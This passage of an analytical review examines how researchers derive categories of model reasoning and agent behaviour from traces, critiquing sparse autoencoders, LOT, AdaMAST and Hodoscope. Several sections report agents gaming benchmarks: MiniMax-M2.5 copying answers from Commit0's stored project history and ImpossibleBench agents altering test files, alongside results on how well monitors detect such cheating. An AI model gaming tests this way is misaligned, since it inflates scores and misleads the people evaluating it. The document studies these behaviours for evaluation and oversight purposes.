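$$\min_z \lVert h - Wz\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The best solution moves each score towards zero by $\lambda/2$ and drops any smaller than that. With $\lambda = 0.4$, a fixed cue such as "wait", with strength 1 in a single direction, keeps a score of 0.8. A strategy that people can express in many ways might have the same total strength spread over 100 directions, with 0.1 in each. All of those scores become zero, so the autoencoder loses the strategy even if it was in the activation. Ma and colleagues present this as a simplified model, and prove a similar result for autoencoders that keep only the $K$ largest scores.

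Proponents have a good reply to part of this. Ma and colleagues limit their conclusion to single features selected by comparing reasoning with web text, and accept that information about reasoning may be spread over many features. That comparison also favours phrases that occur in all kinds of reasoning. The small autoencoders saw only sentences from reasoning traces, so they had to find differences within reasoning, though these can still be differences in wording or subject. The first version of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* argues that having few directions forces the autoencoder to ignore incidental features of language, but the legal categories suggest that it doesn't always ignore them. One could test the claim by paraphrasing sentences and checking whether they stay in the same category.

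Proponents can also cite steering, because it can show that a direction affects what a model does rather than only correlating with it. Ma and colleagues warn that amplifying a feature for "wait" may only make the model write "wait" more often. This is a serious problem for RISE's counts of reflection steps, but less so for the hybrid models, since extra cue words alone are unlikely to close most of a gap in correct answers. The objection applies more strongly to *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2026), because it selects features by their activity around words associated with human reasoning, though it then interprets them as uncertainty, exploration and reflection.

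### Who names the clusters, and which models qualify

The names still come from a language model reading examples. As a check, a person named 15 categories for Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B without seeing the names that the language model o4-mini had given them. These categories came from a different autoencoder than the ten listed above. Eight names matched, six matched partly and one did not. The person tended to describe the subject. For example, the person wrote "Calculate physical properties" where o4-mini had written "Applying Known Formulas". The researchers regard names like o4-mini's as more useful because they describe the function. But the prompt had told o4-mini to find a function, and both names may fit the same sentences equally well.

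The published descriptions also share similarities that the activations probably don't explain. All ten descriptions for Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B state what the category excludes, and the same few exclusions recur: plans, hypotheses, assumptions, definitions and expressions of uncertainty. These may well be the five example categories that the prompt had room for.

Proponents can answer that a bad name does less harm here than in a method where the annotator also forms the groups, since renaming a finished cluster doesn't change which sentences it contains. But the names also influenced which layer and how many categories the researchers chose, because the judge scored the competing taxonomies by reading their names and descriptions.

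Clustering activations requires access to them, which companies that offer a model only through a website or a paid interface do not normally provide. The two studies therefore used open-weight models with at most 32 billion parameters. An outsider could feed a closed model's trace to an open model and cluster the open model's activations, but these would show how the open model processes the text, not how the closed model produced it.

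## Whether induced categories catch what fixed lists miss

Whether researchers cluster text, actions or activations, they usually claim that an induced list describes the traces better than a fixed one and that it reveals strategies nobody had anticipated. These claims need different evidence, because a team could improve its descriptions just by adding familiar behaviours to a short list, without discovering any new strategies.

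Most head-to-head comparisons test only the quality of the description. These are the main ones:

| Comparison | Fixed list | Induced list | Measure | Fixed | Induced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, 100 responses | 4 behaviours | 6 dimensions | Judged reasonable by people | 51% | 92–97% |
| Chen and colleagues, 25 comparisons of models | 4 behaviours | About 18 features | Average accuracy in telling two models apart | 76.8% | 85.4% |
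| Cemri and colleagues, 117 agent traces | 20 categories | 29 codes | Agreement with experts (kappa) | 0.516 | 0.682 |
| Cemri and colleagues, 50 software repairs | 14 failure modes | 30 codes | Tasks solved | 34 | 35 |

The induced list did better every time. It was also longer every time.

### Ratings by people

For CoT Encyclopedia, Lee and colleagues divided 100 responses from their three models equally among four annotators. For each response, the annotators answered yes or no to whether GPT-4o's detailed criteria were plausible, whether the six dimensions summarised those criteria sensibly, and whether each of two analyses of the response was relevant and reasonable. One analysis was based on the four behaviours from Gandhi and colleagues, and the other on the six dimensions. The annotators answered "yes" in 51% of cases for the four-behaviour analysis and in 92–97% for the other three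 questions.

Chance cannot explain such a large gap, since the margin of error with 100 responses is about 10 points for the lower figure and 5 for the higher one. The raters are a bigger concern, because four batches of 25 make exactly 100, so each response apparently had only one rater. The published account of the evaluation gives no measure of agreement, and one unusually strict annotator could have moved the figure for the fixed list by up to 25 points. Lee and colleagues also don't say they hid from the annotators which analysis came from the new method.

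The question probably favours the six dimensions. A short response may contain none of the four behaviours, and an analysis that lists what the model did not do can seem irrelevant even if it is correct. The six dimensions always produce a statement about what the response did, such as "it took a focused approach", which is broad enough to seem reasonable for many responses. Mixing in some analyses written for other responses would have shown whether the annotators were agreeing with the details.

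Lee and colleagues also compared how strongly each list separates their models. They used Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{s}$$

If one model takes a broad approach in 50% of its responses and another in 30%, $d$ is about 0.4. The largest differences on the six dimensions were this size, between the conventional values for small (0.2) and medium (0.5). On the four behaviours, $d$ was about 0.1 and the differences were not statistically significant.

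They take this to mean that the fixed list is not sensitive enough. But they recorded only whether each behaviour was present, which hides differences in how often models use it.

### Telling models apart

LOT's results show how much the choice between presence and frequency matters. Chen and colleagues replaced LOT's list with the four behaviours, keeping the same labelling prompts and the same kind of classifier. LOT was on average 11.7 points more accurate at distinguishing Qwen3-32B from smaller models in its family. But on MATH-500, the two lists did about equally well at distinguishing the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models from the largest one. Gandhi and colleagues had studied the four behaviours in an arithmetic game, and they may suit mathematics better than chemistry or code.

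Chen and colleagues give individual results for another set of comparisons, between AceReason-Nemotron-14B and five other models on five sets of questions. Averaging the 25 accuracies for each combination of list and encoding gives:

| List | Presence of each behaviour | Frequency of each behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Four behaviours | 59.5% | 76.8% |
| LOT | 71.6% | 85.4% |

LOT's list does better than the four behaviours with either encoding, by 12.1 points for presence and 8.5 for frequency. Counting the four behaviours instead of noting their presence adds 17.3 points, more than switching to LOT's list does. The four behaviours with counts also beat LOT's list without counts in 17 of the 25 comparisons. A team that records only whether a behaviour occurs might therefore gain more from counting it than from inducing a new list.

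Some of the gaps amount to only a few traces. The AIME test set has 15 questions, and therefore 30 traces per pair of models, so an accuracy of 80% against 67% means 24 correct identifications against 20.

The length of LOT's list probably explains part of its lead. In five runs on one pair of models, LOT produced an average of 18 features. If each feature is either present or absent, 18 features allow more than 260,000 different profiles of a trace, compared with 16 for four features. The longer list can therefore give the classifier much more information about each trace, even if the individual features are no better. LOT also selects its features to separate the two models being compared, while the fixed list uses the same four behaviours for every pair. The accuracies are for unseen traces, so LOT's lead isn't simply the result of fitting noise.

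Two fairly easy checks would separate the effect of length from the effect of reading the traces. Researchers could keep only LOT's four most useful features, chosen using the training traces, and compare those with the four behaviours. They could also replace the four behaviours with a long fixed list, such as the 28 elements that Li and colleagues took from cognitive science. If the 28 elements did as well as LOT, most of LOT's advantage would come from having more categories.

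### Lists of failures

The comparison in *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* is fairer in this respect, because the fixed list had 20 categories. It uses TRAIL, a set of 117 traces from agents answering questions that a general assistant might receive. Four software engineers had labelled the failures in them. Cemri and colleagues had a panel of four language models label the traces with the same prompts, once with TRAIL's 20 categories and once with 29 codes that AdaMAST had induced without the engineers' labels. The panel's agreement with the engineers was 0.516 with TRAIL's categories and 0.682 with the induced codes.

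This is surprising because the engineers had themselves used the 20 categories. One reason may be that Cemri and colleagues measured agreement on three broad areas of failure (reasoning, planning and system), so the panel did not have to choose the same category as the engineers. On the 20 individual categories, the panel's agreement with the engineers was only about 0.34. The kappa of 0.682 for the induced codes also comes from a lenient rule that counts an area if just one of the four models reports a failure in it. Kappa fell to 0.500 when two models had to report a failure and to 0.307 when three did. There are no matching figures for TRAIL's categories. The 95% interval for 0.682 runs from 0.608 to 0.754, but 0.516 has no published interval.

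A language model matched 28 of the 29 induced codes to a TRAIL category. The engineers' list therefore already covered nearly every kind of failure that AdaMAST found, though in broader terms. For example, TRAIL's single category for misinterpreting tool output corresponds to six induced codes, including extracting the wrong passage, misreading an image or recording, and failing to reconcile two sources. Concrete codes like these may well help an annotator notice a failure that a general name does not bring to mind. This supports the claim that induced codes describe failures better, but it's weak evidence that they catch failures the engineers didn't anticipate.

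Cemri and colleagues also tested whether an induced list helps agents more than MAST's fourteen failure modes. The coding agent SWE-agent attempted 50 software repairs and solved 25 without checking its work. When it paused at three points to check its recent work, it solved 30 by reflecting in its own words, 34 using MAST, and 35 using the induced list. Each condition had only one run, so the one-task advantage over MAST could easily disappear in a second run. Over three runs of 50 tasks, Claude Code, another coding agent, solved 106 with the induced list and 101 with MAST.

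The largest test used 655 olympiad problems and a program that repeatedly rewrites an agent system in response to its failures. The final system solved 91.9% of the problems when the program used the induced list and 89.5% when it used MAST, a fixed list. The difference is 16 problems, but each figure comes from a single run of the program.

These results slightly favour the induced list. For SWE-agent, replacing free reflection with any list of named failures helped more than replacing MAST with an induced list. Cemri and colleagues accept that fixed lists remain competitive, but argue that an induced list adds the many uncommon failures specific to one role or subject.

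Cemri and colleagues used failure lists to choose the best of five attempts at each of a set of command-line tasks. The list induced from those tasks beat MAST by 1.1 to 4.5 points, depending on the agent. But a list induced from olympiad mathematics matched or slightly beat the command-line list for all three agents. Cemri and colleagues explain that their selection program relies mainly on general features of an attempt. If so, its success is weak evidence that the categories fit the traces well.

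### Three behaviours outside the short list

Better agreement or accuracy cannot show that a strategy was unanticipated, so the evidence for that must come from individual examples. Chen and colleagues describe three strategies that the fixed list of four behaviours does not cover. But a list of four leaves out most of what people do when they solve problems, so a harder test is whether a person reading the same traces would have listed those strategies too. Chen and colleagues did not have people code the traces, so the answer can only be an informed guess.

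The first behaviour found was "visualizing" molecules. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B sometimes wrote out a compound's structural formula to examine its bonds. A researcher writing a general list of reasoning behaviours might well omit this, but chemistry students learn to do it too, so a reader who knew some chemistry would probably have recognised and listed it.

The category did let Chen and colleagues find that the behaviour is associated with wrong answers. For Qwen3-32B, the odds of a correct answer when the model wrote out a structure were less than half the odds when it did not (an odds ratio of 0.43). They suggest that this is because plain text represents complex structures badly, especially rings. However, the models may write out structures more often when a question is hard, in which case the behaviour would not be the cause of the errors.

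The second find is that Phi-4-reasoning-plus repeatedly checks its answer's format. On the CRUXEval programming questions, it used many more steps than AceReason to confirm that its answer had the required tags and no extra words, although both models answered about 84% of the questions correctly. Chen and colleagues point out that this habit makes sense after reinforcement learning, because the reward program must extract the answer and may reject one in the wrong format.

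Some evidence of what human readers would do in this case comes from Zoumpoulidi and colleagues, who recognised similar repetition in a related model, Phi-4-reasoning, after an unusual count led them to read some of its traces. People can recognise the behaviour, but something has to draw their attention to it, and an induced list with a category for format checks does that more directly than an unusual count.

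The third find is that Seed-Coder-8B-Reasoning, whose developers had trained its reasoning only on programming, used Python for mathematics. In 20% of the MATH-500 questions, it wrote a Python function and then worked through what the code would do, since it couldn't run it. Asked about the proper divisors of 284, for example, it outlined the method in pseudocode and then wrote the program, whereas Qwen3-8B calculated the result directly. Qwen3-8B used code-based reasoning in only 2% of the questions, and in those it only read code that the question supplied for drawing a diagram. Anyone comparing a programming model with a general one would probably have thought of this behaviour beforehand, and a text search could have counted it.

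People would have little trouble recognising or describing any of these three strategies. But the examples show that an annotator can notice behaviour specific to one subject or model without anyone writing a separate list for each.

### Answers left in a project's history

Hodoscope's main discovery has stronger support, because fixing the problem changed the scores. In the Commit0 benchmark, agents must rewrite code that the benchmark's developers removed from software projects. The developers had left the removed code in each project's stored history, where an agent could find and copy it. Zhong and colleagues compared the actions of 15 models and saw a cluster that was unusually common for MiniMax-M2.5, an open-weight model. They looked at a few actions in the cluster and found the model copying the original code.

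After receiving a report of the flaw, the benchmark's maintainers removed the old history and tested the models again. MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. The scores are consistent with a set of only 16 tasks, in which case MiniMax-M2.5 lost five tasks and the others lost two each. A two-task loss could partly reflect ordinary variation between runs. MiniMax-M2.5's running time also rose from 376 to 1,404 seconds, as would be expected if it had been copying the code rather than writing it.

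Nobody had previously reported this flaw in Commit0, but the type of behaviour was known. Zhong and colleagues cite a September 2025 report of agents exploiting the same kind of flaw in SWE-bench, another coding benchmark. A fixed list updated after that report could have included "copies the answer from the project's history", and a simple search for the relevant commands would then have found many cases.

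A person reading MiniMax-M2.5's actions would also have found the exploit. About 17% of the actions exploited the history, and Zhong and colleagues calculate that someone opening the model's actions at random would have reached one of these after about six. Hodoscope's ranking put one first, which saved little reading within this model's traces. The software mainly helped by directing attention to one model and one kind of action among more than 18,000.

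Hodoscope saves more effort when the behaviour is rare. Zhong and colleagues also tested it on ImpossibleBench, whose coding tasks an agent can pass only by cheating. Changes to test files made up 1.1% of the actions. A reviewer using Hodoscope's ranking reached the first such change after about 4 actions, compared with 91 in random order. But the benchmark's developers had already described this kind of cheating, so the result measures how quickly a reviewer can find a known behaviour.

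It also matters who recognises the behaviour as a problem. Zhong and colleagues showed the language model Claude Opus 4.6 an action from SWE-bench in which an agent had looked up a fix in the project's history. The model called the action "a routine investigation step" and saw a problem only after they described the known exploit. They tried only one case, but it suggests that an annotator could produce an accurate category, such as "inspects the project's history", without anyone realising that it included cheating. The discovery on Commit0 depended on comparing models and on a person who understood the benchmark's purpose.

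### Old categories in the new prompts

Critics can object that annotator models reuse the old categories. The clearest example is LOT's prompt, which gives the annotator the four familiar behaviours as examples. This also complicates the comparison with the fixed list, because if the annotator adds versions of these four behaviours wherever they help to distinguish the models, the comparison is partly between the four behaviours and the same four plus others.

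Chen and colleagues have a partial answer. They instruct the annotator to go beyond the examples, and they replace the models' real names with code names such as "Omelet" so that the annotator cannot rely on what it has learned about those models. The molecules and format checks also show that the annotator proposes behaviours beyond the examples.

However, telling a model to look beyond the examples may not be enough. Zhong and colleagues asked language models to detect cheating on ImpossibleBench, with and without six examples in the prompt. The prompt described the examples as non-exhaustive and told the model to use its own judgement. Adding the examples raised the AUC for separating cheating from honest work from 0.619 to 0.684 for GPT-4o-mini, but lowered it from 0.967 to 0.926 for GPT-5.4-mini. At a threshold that falsely flagged 5% of honest traces, GPT-5.4-mini caught 86% of the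 cheating without the examples and 58% with them.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that the examples may have anchored the stronger model on particular kinds of cheating. LOT's examples could narrow the annotator's search in a similar way, although proposing categories is a different task from detecting cheating.

AdaMAST has a similar problem because a language model suggests likely failures for two of its three axes. Cemri and colleagues reply that the pipeline keeps only suggestions that the traces support, and that the role-specific codes come entirely from the traces.

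Even for roles, though, the prompt gives "solver", "checker", "refiner" and "coordinator" as examples, and the published codes for the olympiad system concern the same four roles. These roles are common in such systems, so the match may have nothing to do with the prompt. The codes for TRAIL concern a "tracker" and an "orchestrator", which were not among the examples. This supports the reply that the pipeline can go beyond the prompt's examples.

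### A run without the examples

Chen and colleagues do not report the most obvious control, a run of LOT without the four example behaviours in its prompt. The experiment would use the same traces, annotator and number of updates to compare three versions of the prompt: the original, one without the four behaviours and the stages of problem solving, and one that replaces both with examples from a different theory. Each version would need several runs because the annotator's output varies.

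Raters who did not know which prompt had produced which list would then count the features that match the four behaviours and those that match none. The researchers would also compare how accurately the lists identify unseen traces. If the lists followed whichever examples the prompt contained, the categories would depend a good deal on the prompt. If removing the examples produced more features outside the four, the original prompt had probably caused the annotator to overlook some behaviour. If the four behaviours appeared equally often in every version, the examples would have made little difference. For AdaMAST, the equivalent test would skip the initial suggestions and propose every code directly from the traces.

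Removing examples from a prompt doesn't remove what the annotator learned in training. To test whether this training influences its categories, researchers could edit some traces to include an artificial habit with no established name, such as restating the problem's sentences in reverse order before every calculation. They could then see whether the annotator gives the habit its own category or files it under a familiar one such as verification.

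They would also need people to code a sample of unedited traces without a list. A behaviour that the annotator found and these people missed would be better evidence of an unanticipated strategy than one that is merely absent from a list of four.

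## Whether the categories describe strategy or writing style

A behaviour that appears on no earlier list may still be only a way of writing. If one model begins its checks with "wait" and another with "to confirm", a pipeline could split the same strategy into two categories. It could also group a real check with a sentence that only announces one. People who label traces with a fixed list face the same problems, but they start from definitions of strategies. The definitions in an induced list come from the text, so any regular feature of the text can become a category.

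### The sceptic's case

Sceptics find weaknesses at every stage of the process. Clusters of embedded text may reflect phrasing or topic rather than strategy. An annotator model reads only what the studied model wrote, so it can label a method as careful because the tone is careful. LOT has the further weakness that it looks for anything that distinguishes two models, and a verbal habit can do that as well as a strategy can.

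Such habits can be enough to identify a model. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to predict which model had written a text. According to Chen and colleagues, the study covered models without long reasoning, such as Grok-2 and Gemini-1.5, and the networks were highly accurate. To find out what the networks relied on, Sun and colleagues altered selected properties of the texts and measured how much the accuracy changed. Chen and colleagues object that Sun and colleagues chose these properties themselves, so the networks may have relied on others. This objection also supports the sceptic's view, because it means models may have recognisable habits that nobody knows to look for.

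Agents have verbal habits too. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared the wording of 80 models and found a trait they call "energetic". Energetic models narrate their looking and checking with phrases such as "let me check" and "Great, I can see". Claude models from 4.0 to 4.5 scored high on this trait, and GPT-5.6 scored low. An annotator could easily record more verification for the Claude models than for GPT-5.6, even if they all ran the same tests, because the Claude models announce it more often.

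This evidence shows that style could explain the categories, but not that it does. Because LOT works with named behaviours, it can't use punctuation or word frequencies as freely as a neural network can. Its results for the Qwen3 family are also hard to explain by phrasing alone. The developers trained the smaller Qwen3 models to imitate Qwen3-32B, which should have made their phrasing more alike, yet LOT distinguished the smallest from the largest with 80–93% accuracy. The smaller models do repeat themselves more, for example by restating several times that the net field inside a conductor is zero. Such repetition is partly a reasoning fault and partly a matter of length and wording.

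### Removing the original wording

Rewriting each segment before embedding it should weaken the influence of wording. Hodoscope does this with two-line summaries. Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of these summaries by running the software with and without them, again counting the actions a reviewer would have to open to reach the first confirmed misbehaviour.

Besides Commit0 and ImpossibleBench, they used 4,006 actions that the coding model IQuest-Coder-V1 took on SWE-bench. The SWE-bench set-up was outdated and had the same kind of flaw as Commit0. Of the actions, 79 used the command that displays a project's stored history. The table gives averages over ten runs, each using a random half of the actions.

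| Test | With summaries | With raw text | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 8 | 91 |
| IQuest-Coder-V1 on SWE-bench | 3 | 31 | 29 |

For IQuest-Coder-V1, ranking actions by raw text was no better than opening them at random. In the other two tests, the loss was small and varied so much between runs that it may partly be chance. The summaries also could not have helped much on Commit0, because the misbehaviour was so common.

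Raw text may have done well in the ImpossibleBench test because both groups of actions came from GPT-5, which worked on ordinary tasks in one group and impossible ones in the other. Its writing habits were presumably much the same in both, so they could not create many false differences. The IQuest-Coder-V1 test compared that model with four others, whose raw text differed in writing habits as well as in actions. This explanation is a guess based on only three tests, and the variety of software projects may matter just as much.

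The benefit does not seem to depend on how a particular model phrases its summaries. When Zhong and colleagues switched to a weaker summariser (GPT-4o-mini) and a different embedding model, a reviewer still reached the first misbehaviour after two to four actions.

The experiment is good evidence that wording can hide a behaviour and that summaries can reveal it, but it is weaker evidence about reasoning traces. The summaries mainly remove project-specific names, and tool calls contain little prose whose tone could mislead. Zhong and colleagues also measured only how quickly a reviewer would find one kind of misbehaviour, and a reviewer could find it quickly even if most other clusters reflected vocabulary. A summariser that describes hesitant text in hesitant terms would also carry that tone into the embedding.

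### Grouping by method instead of by sentence

Analysts can also reduce the influence of wording by clustering longer segments of each trace. Suppose many traces add the whole numbers from 1 to 100. Some pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99 and so on, some use the formula $n(n+1)/2$, and some add the numbers in blocks of ten. Clustering the sentences by meaning would group "that makes 50 pairs of 101" with "101 times 50" despite their different phrasing. But the cluster would represent a statement, and several methods could lead to the same statement.

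If the analyst instead labels each stretch of a trace by the method it carries out, the labels can show that a model paired the numbers and then checked the total with the formula. Wording matters less within a stretch, but it can still affect where the boundaries are drawn, because an annotator that looks for cues such as "alternatively" or "the formula" will miss a change of method that occurs without them. Someone also has to decide what counts as one method, since textbooks often derive the formula by pairing the numbers. Labels this specific work only for one question or a few similar ones, so they are of little use for comparing a model's behaviour across subjects.

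### Controlling for the task and the software

When traces come from many different questions, the labels may reflect the question as much as the model. Lee and colleagues found that questions with similar embeddings tended to get responses with similar patterns, and that question similarity accounted for about 40% of the variation in pattern similarity ($R^2 = 0.405$). They conclude that models approach related problems in related ways, but related problems also share vocabulary, which may partly explain why GPT-4o assigned similar labels.

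Zhao and colleagues tried to separate the model's contribution to an agent's behaviour from that of its circumstances. Their sample of 27,803 trajectories, drawn from 345,667, covers 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and runs it as an agent. They computed two sets of features for each trajectory. The 211 functional features describe how often, when and in what order the agent performs the ten top-level actions from Act-ONOMY. The 107 linguistic features come from LIWC-22, a dictionary that sorts English words into categories such as pronouns, politeness and certainty. The action labels come from a fixed list, but an annotator applying an induced list would face the same difficulty.

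For each feature, with value $y_i$ in trajectory $i$, they fitted

$$y_i = \mu + \alpha_{t(i)} + \beta_{h(i)} + \gamma_{m(i)} + e_i$$

where $\mu$ is a constant, $\alpha$ the effect of the task, $\beta$ the effect of the harness, $\gamma$ the effect of the model and $e$ whatever remains. They then subtracted the task and harness effects. If science tasks raise the share of planning by ten points for every model, for instance, this adjustment keeps a model from looking like a planner merely because it did more science tasks.

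A feature counted as a trait if it was stable across a model's runs on the same task, ranked the models similarly on different tasks, and differed enough between models. By this standard, 45% of the linguistic features (48) were traits, compared with 15% of the functional features (31). By these measures, the way models write distinguishes them more reliably than the actions an annotator sees in their traces.

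Part of this difference is probably measurement error. LIWC-22 matches words against a dictionary, while the action labels come from an annotator model, GPT-OSS-120B, that agreed poorly with a person. Over 56 steps, the overall kappa was 0.30, compared with Gao and colleagues' 0.74 for a different annotator on tidier text. GPT-OSS-120B found planning in 22 steps and reasoning in 18, whereas the person found them in 11 and 8. For evaluation, the kappa was −0.16, slightly worse than chance. The share of evaluation also did not qualify as a trait, which may reflect the annotator's errors more than how models check their work.

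Zhao and colleagues reduced the functional features to two traits, "planful" and "deliberate", by looking for features that rise and fall together. A planful model's trace includes a statement of what it will do next at almost every step, so a model that plans without writing the plan down gets a low score. Almost every OpenAI model scored below average on this trait. GPT-5-mini was 1.46 standard deviations below, but Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) point out in *Divergent Paths* that this model does not expose its reasoning, so its low score may mean only that its planning is missing from its trace.

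A "deliberate" model analyses what it has just observed before it acts. Across the 78 models with published scores, this trait correlates at about 0.6 with "talkative", which measures whether a model writes in full sentences or terse notes. The correlation falls to about 0.3 without six older models, including GPT-4o and three Llama models. Models that analyse more may need full sentences to do it, or the annotator may see more analysis in text written in full sentences. Adjusting for task and harness cannot show which explanation is right, because the model's writing habits remain in the data.

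### Predicting success

A category that describes strategy will often help explain why some attempts succeed, whereas a habit of phrasing usually should not. Comparing models is a poor test of this because planfulness correlates across models with both success ($r = 0.38$) and release date ($r = 0.42$), and newer models may succeed more often for many other reasons.

Gill and colleagues made a better comparison, between runs of the same model on the same task. This keeps the subject constant and the model's writing habits nearly constant. They collected 50 runs per task from DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking and GPT-5-mini, on tasks in customer service, function calling (choosing software functions and supplying their inputs) and medical diagnosis. They used only tasks where the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others.

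They embedded each action and the environment's reply, but not the model's reasoning. HDBSCAN then clustered the steps of each task, which turned every run into a sequence of cluster labels. A simple classifier trained on some of the runs predicted the outcomes of the rest.

The classifier predicted a run's outcome using only which clusters the run visited and how often. It reached an AUC of 0.86–0.92 on customer service, 0.86–0.91 on function calling and 0.69–0.79 on diagnosis. The clusters therefore preserve information relevant to the outcome, and differences in style between models cannot explain this result.

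The information the categories preserve may not be about the agent's strategy, though. For DeepSeek-V3.2 on customer service, clusters of the environment's replies alone gave an AUC of 0.955, compared with 0.893 for clusters of the agent's actions. A reply can show that a run is going badly, such as when a request has failed, without describing the choice that led to it. The order of the steps also added little in most cases, although many strategies depend on order. An exception was GPT-5-mini on function calling, where including pairs of consecutive clusters raised the AUC from 0.913 to 0.948.

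Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking was the only one of the three models that exposed its reasoning, so Gill and colleagues could test what reasoning text adds only for this model, on customer service. They compared two ways of representing a run, the average of its embeddings and its sequence of cluster labels:

| What the classifier received | Average of embeddings | Cluster labels |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and replies | 0.910 | 0.916 |
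| Reasoning alone | 0.886 | 0.790 |
| Actions, replies and reasoning | 0.906 | 0.852 |

Clustering lost much of the information about success in the reasoning text, but none of it in the actions and replies. When Gill and colleagues clustered all three together, including the reasoning made the predictions worse. A sceptic would expect this if clusters of reasoning text mostly reflect wording or topic. However, the experiment doesn't identify what the clusters reflect, and one model on one benchmark is limited evidence.

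A category can describe an agent's strategy accurately and still fail to predict success if success on the task does not depend on strategy. Gill and colleagues tested for this in the medical diagnosis scenarios by rerunning them without letting the models order tests. In 62–83% of scenarios, depending on the model, they could not confirm a meaningful fall in the success rate, probably because the models often knew enough medicine to guess the diagnosis. The researchers left those scenarios out of the evaluation.

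### Editing the steps

Researchers can test for causation by changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answers improve. Chen and colleagues wanted to change it with instructions, but a simple trial suggested that models would not follow them. They told open-weight reasoning models to begin their reasoning with the sentence "I am a large language model." None did so reliably, and the Qwen3 models often wrote the sentence only after they had finished reasoning.

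They therefore edited finished traces. The model first summarised its own trace, paragraph by paragraph, as a list of steps. It then added steps that tended to appear with correct answers and removed those that tended to appear with wrong ones. For Qwen3-0.6B, checking whether a method applied to the problem was strongly associated with correct answers, while repeatedly evaluating the same information was more common with wrong ones. Finally, the model expanded the edited list into a full trace and used it to answer the question.

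Accuracy on GPQA rose by 3.3–5.7% for the Qwen3 models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters, averaged over ten runs. Summarising and expanding a trace might help by itself, so Chen and colleagues also had the models expand their unedited summaries. The edited versions did significantly better. This is the strongest evidence that at least some of LOT's categories describe more than style, because the same model wrote both versions by the same procedure and they differed mainly in their steps.

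Qwen3-1.7B was an exception. Its accuracy fell so far after summarising that even the edited traces did worse than the originals. The edited traces still did better than the unedited expansions, which is the comparison that matters for judging the categories, but the procedure cannot be relied on to improve a model.

The edits changed several behaviours together, so the improvement can't be attributed to any single category. An added step such as "check whether this law applies" also gives the model another opportunity to recall a relevant fact, and the fact may help more than the check. Chen and colleagues used correlations on GPQA to choose which steps to add or remove, then tested the edits on GPQA, so the same edits might not help elsewhere. The result also doesn't extend to features that help to identify a model but have no connection with correct answers, and those features could still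 be habits of phrasing.

### Instructing the model to reason differently

Lee and colleagues did use instructions. For each of their six dimensions, they calculated which of the two patterns accompanied correct answers more often, averaged over three models, and told the models to follow that pattern. Accuracy on GPQA-Diamond rose from 72.7% to 79.1%, and to 81.0% when a classifier chose the patterns for each question.

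The rise looks impressive, but Lee and colleagues kept the answers that were already right and reran only the wrong ones. The score could hardly fall. GPQA questions have four options, so if 72.7% was the score on the first attempt, guessing at random on the remaining questions would be expected to give

$$72.7 + \frac{27.3}{4} \approx 79.5\%$$

which is slightly more than the favourable instructions achieved. The rise alone is therefore no evidence that the patterns matter.

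Lee and colleagues also tried two other instructions on the same questions, one with randomly chosen patterns and one with the patterns that had accompanied fewer correct answers. Every rerun benefits from being a second attempt, so the choice of pattern can explain only how much better the favourable instructions did than these two.

Even a clear margin would leave some doubt about what the models changed. A model told to reason "top-down" may adopt top-down vocabulary without changing its steps, or ignore the instruction while it reasons, as the models in Chen and colleagues' trial did, though a general approach may be easier to follow than an order to write a particular sentence in a particular place. Labelling the new responses without knowing which instruction each model received would at least show whether the responses had moved to the requested pattern.

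### A paraphrase test

A more direct test is to change the wording and the strategy separately and see which change moves the label. In this invented example, a model checks a multiplication:

| Version | Text | Strategy | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "Wait, let me double-check. 14 × 15 is 210, because 140 + 70 = 210." | Recalculates | – |
| Paraphrase | "Splitting 15 into 10 and 5 gives 140 and 70, which again add up to 210." | Same | Changed |
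| Changed strategy | "Wait, let me double-check. 14 × 15 is 210, because that was the result above." | Repeats the result | Same |

If the category describes strategy, the original and the paraphrase should get the same label, and the third version should get a different one. If it describes style, the third version will get the same label as the original, because both begin with wording typical of a check.

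Annotators sometimes change their minds about identical text, so the researchers also need to label the original twice. Let $c_0$ be the share of labels that change on this second reading, $c_w$ the share that change when only the wording does, and $c_s$ the share that change when only the strategy does. Then

$$\text{effect of wording} = c_w - c_0, \qquad \text{effect of strategy} = c_s - c_0$$

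Suppose that, of 200 segments, 10 get a new label on the second reading, 24 after a paraphrase and 130 after a change of strategy. The effect of wording is 12% − 5% = 7 percentage points and the effect of strategy is 65% − 5% = 60 points, so these categories would mostly describe strategy. Calculating the figures for each category separately is useful because one list can mix categories that describe strategy with ones that describe style, and a good average could hide a category that depends entirely on the word "wait".

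The versions are difficult to make. A language model asked for a paraphrase may drop a check, correct a mistake or add an explanation, so people who haven't seen the labels should confirm that the steps are the same. Using several models to write the paraphrases would reduce the risk that the labels depend on one model's habits. Researchers also have to decide which strategies to change, so the test covers only changes that somebody has thought of. Chen and colleagues noted the same limitation in the work of Sun and colleagues.

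Tool-use traces make some of these checks easier. If researchers rewrite an agent's messages but leave its tool calls alone, a label for what the agent did should stay the same. Researchers can also remove a test run but keep the sentence "I'll verify that this works" that preceded it. If an annotator still records verification, it is labelling the agent's stated intention to test.

LOT could be tested by having one model paraphrase another's traces. If the classifier then attributed the traces to the paraphrasing model, the features would reflect the writing, whereas if it still attributed them to the original model, the features would more likely reflect the steps. Chen and colleagues' editing procedure already produces most of the material for a first version of this test. Expanding an unedited summary keeps roughly the same steps in new words, and expanding an edited one changes the steps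 while the same model does the writing. LOT's annotator could label both for comparison with the original trace. The results for Qwen3-1.7B suggest leaving out any model whose accuracy falls after summarising, because the summary has probably damaged its reasoning as well as rephrased it.

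## Whether repeated runs give the same categories

Even categories that describe strategy can depend on chance, because the wording of LOT's annotator is partly random. A second run on the same traces may miss some behaviours and split others in two. If the categories change much between runs of the pipeline, a finding such as "model A verifies more than model B" may hold in one run but not the next.

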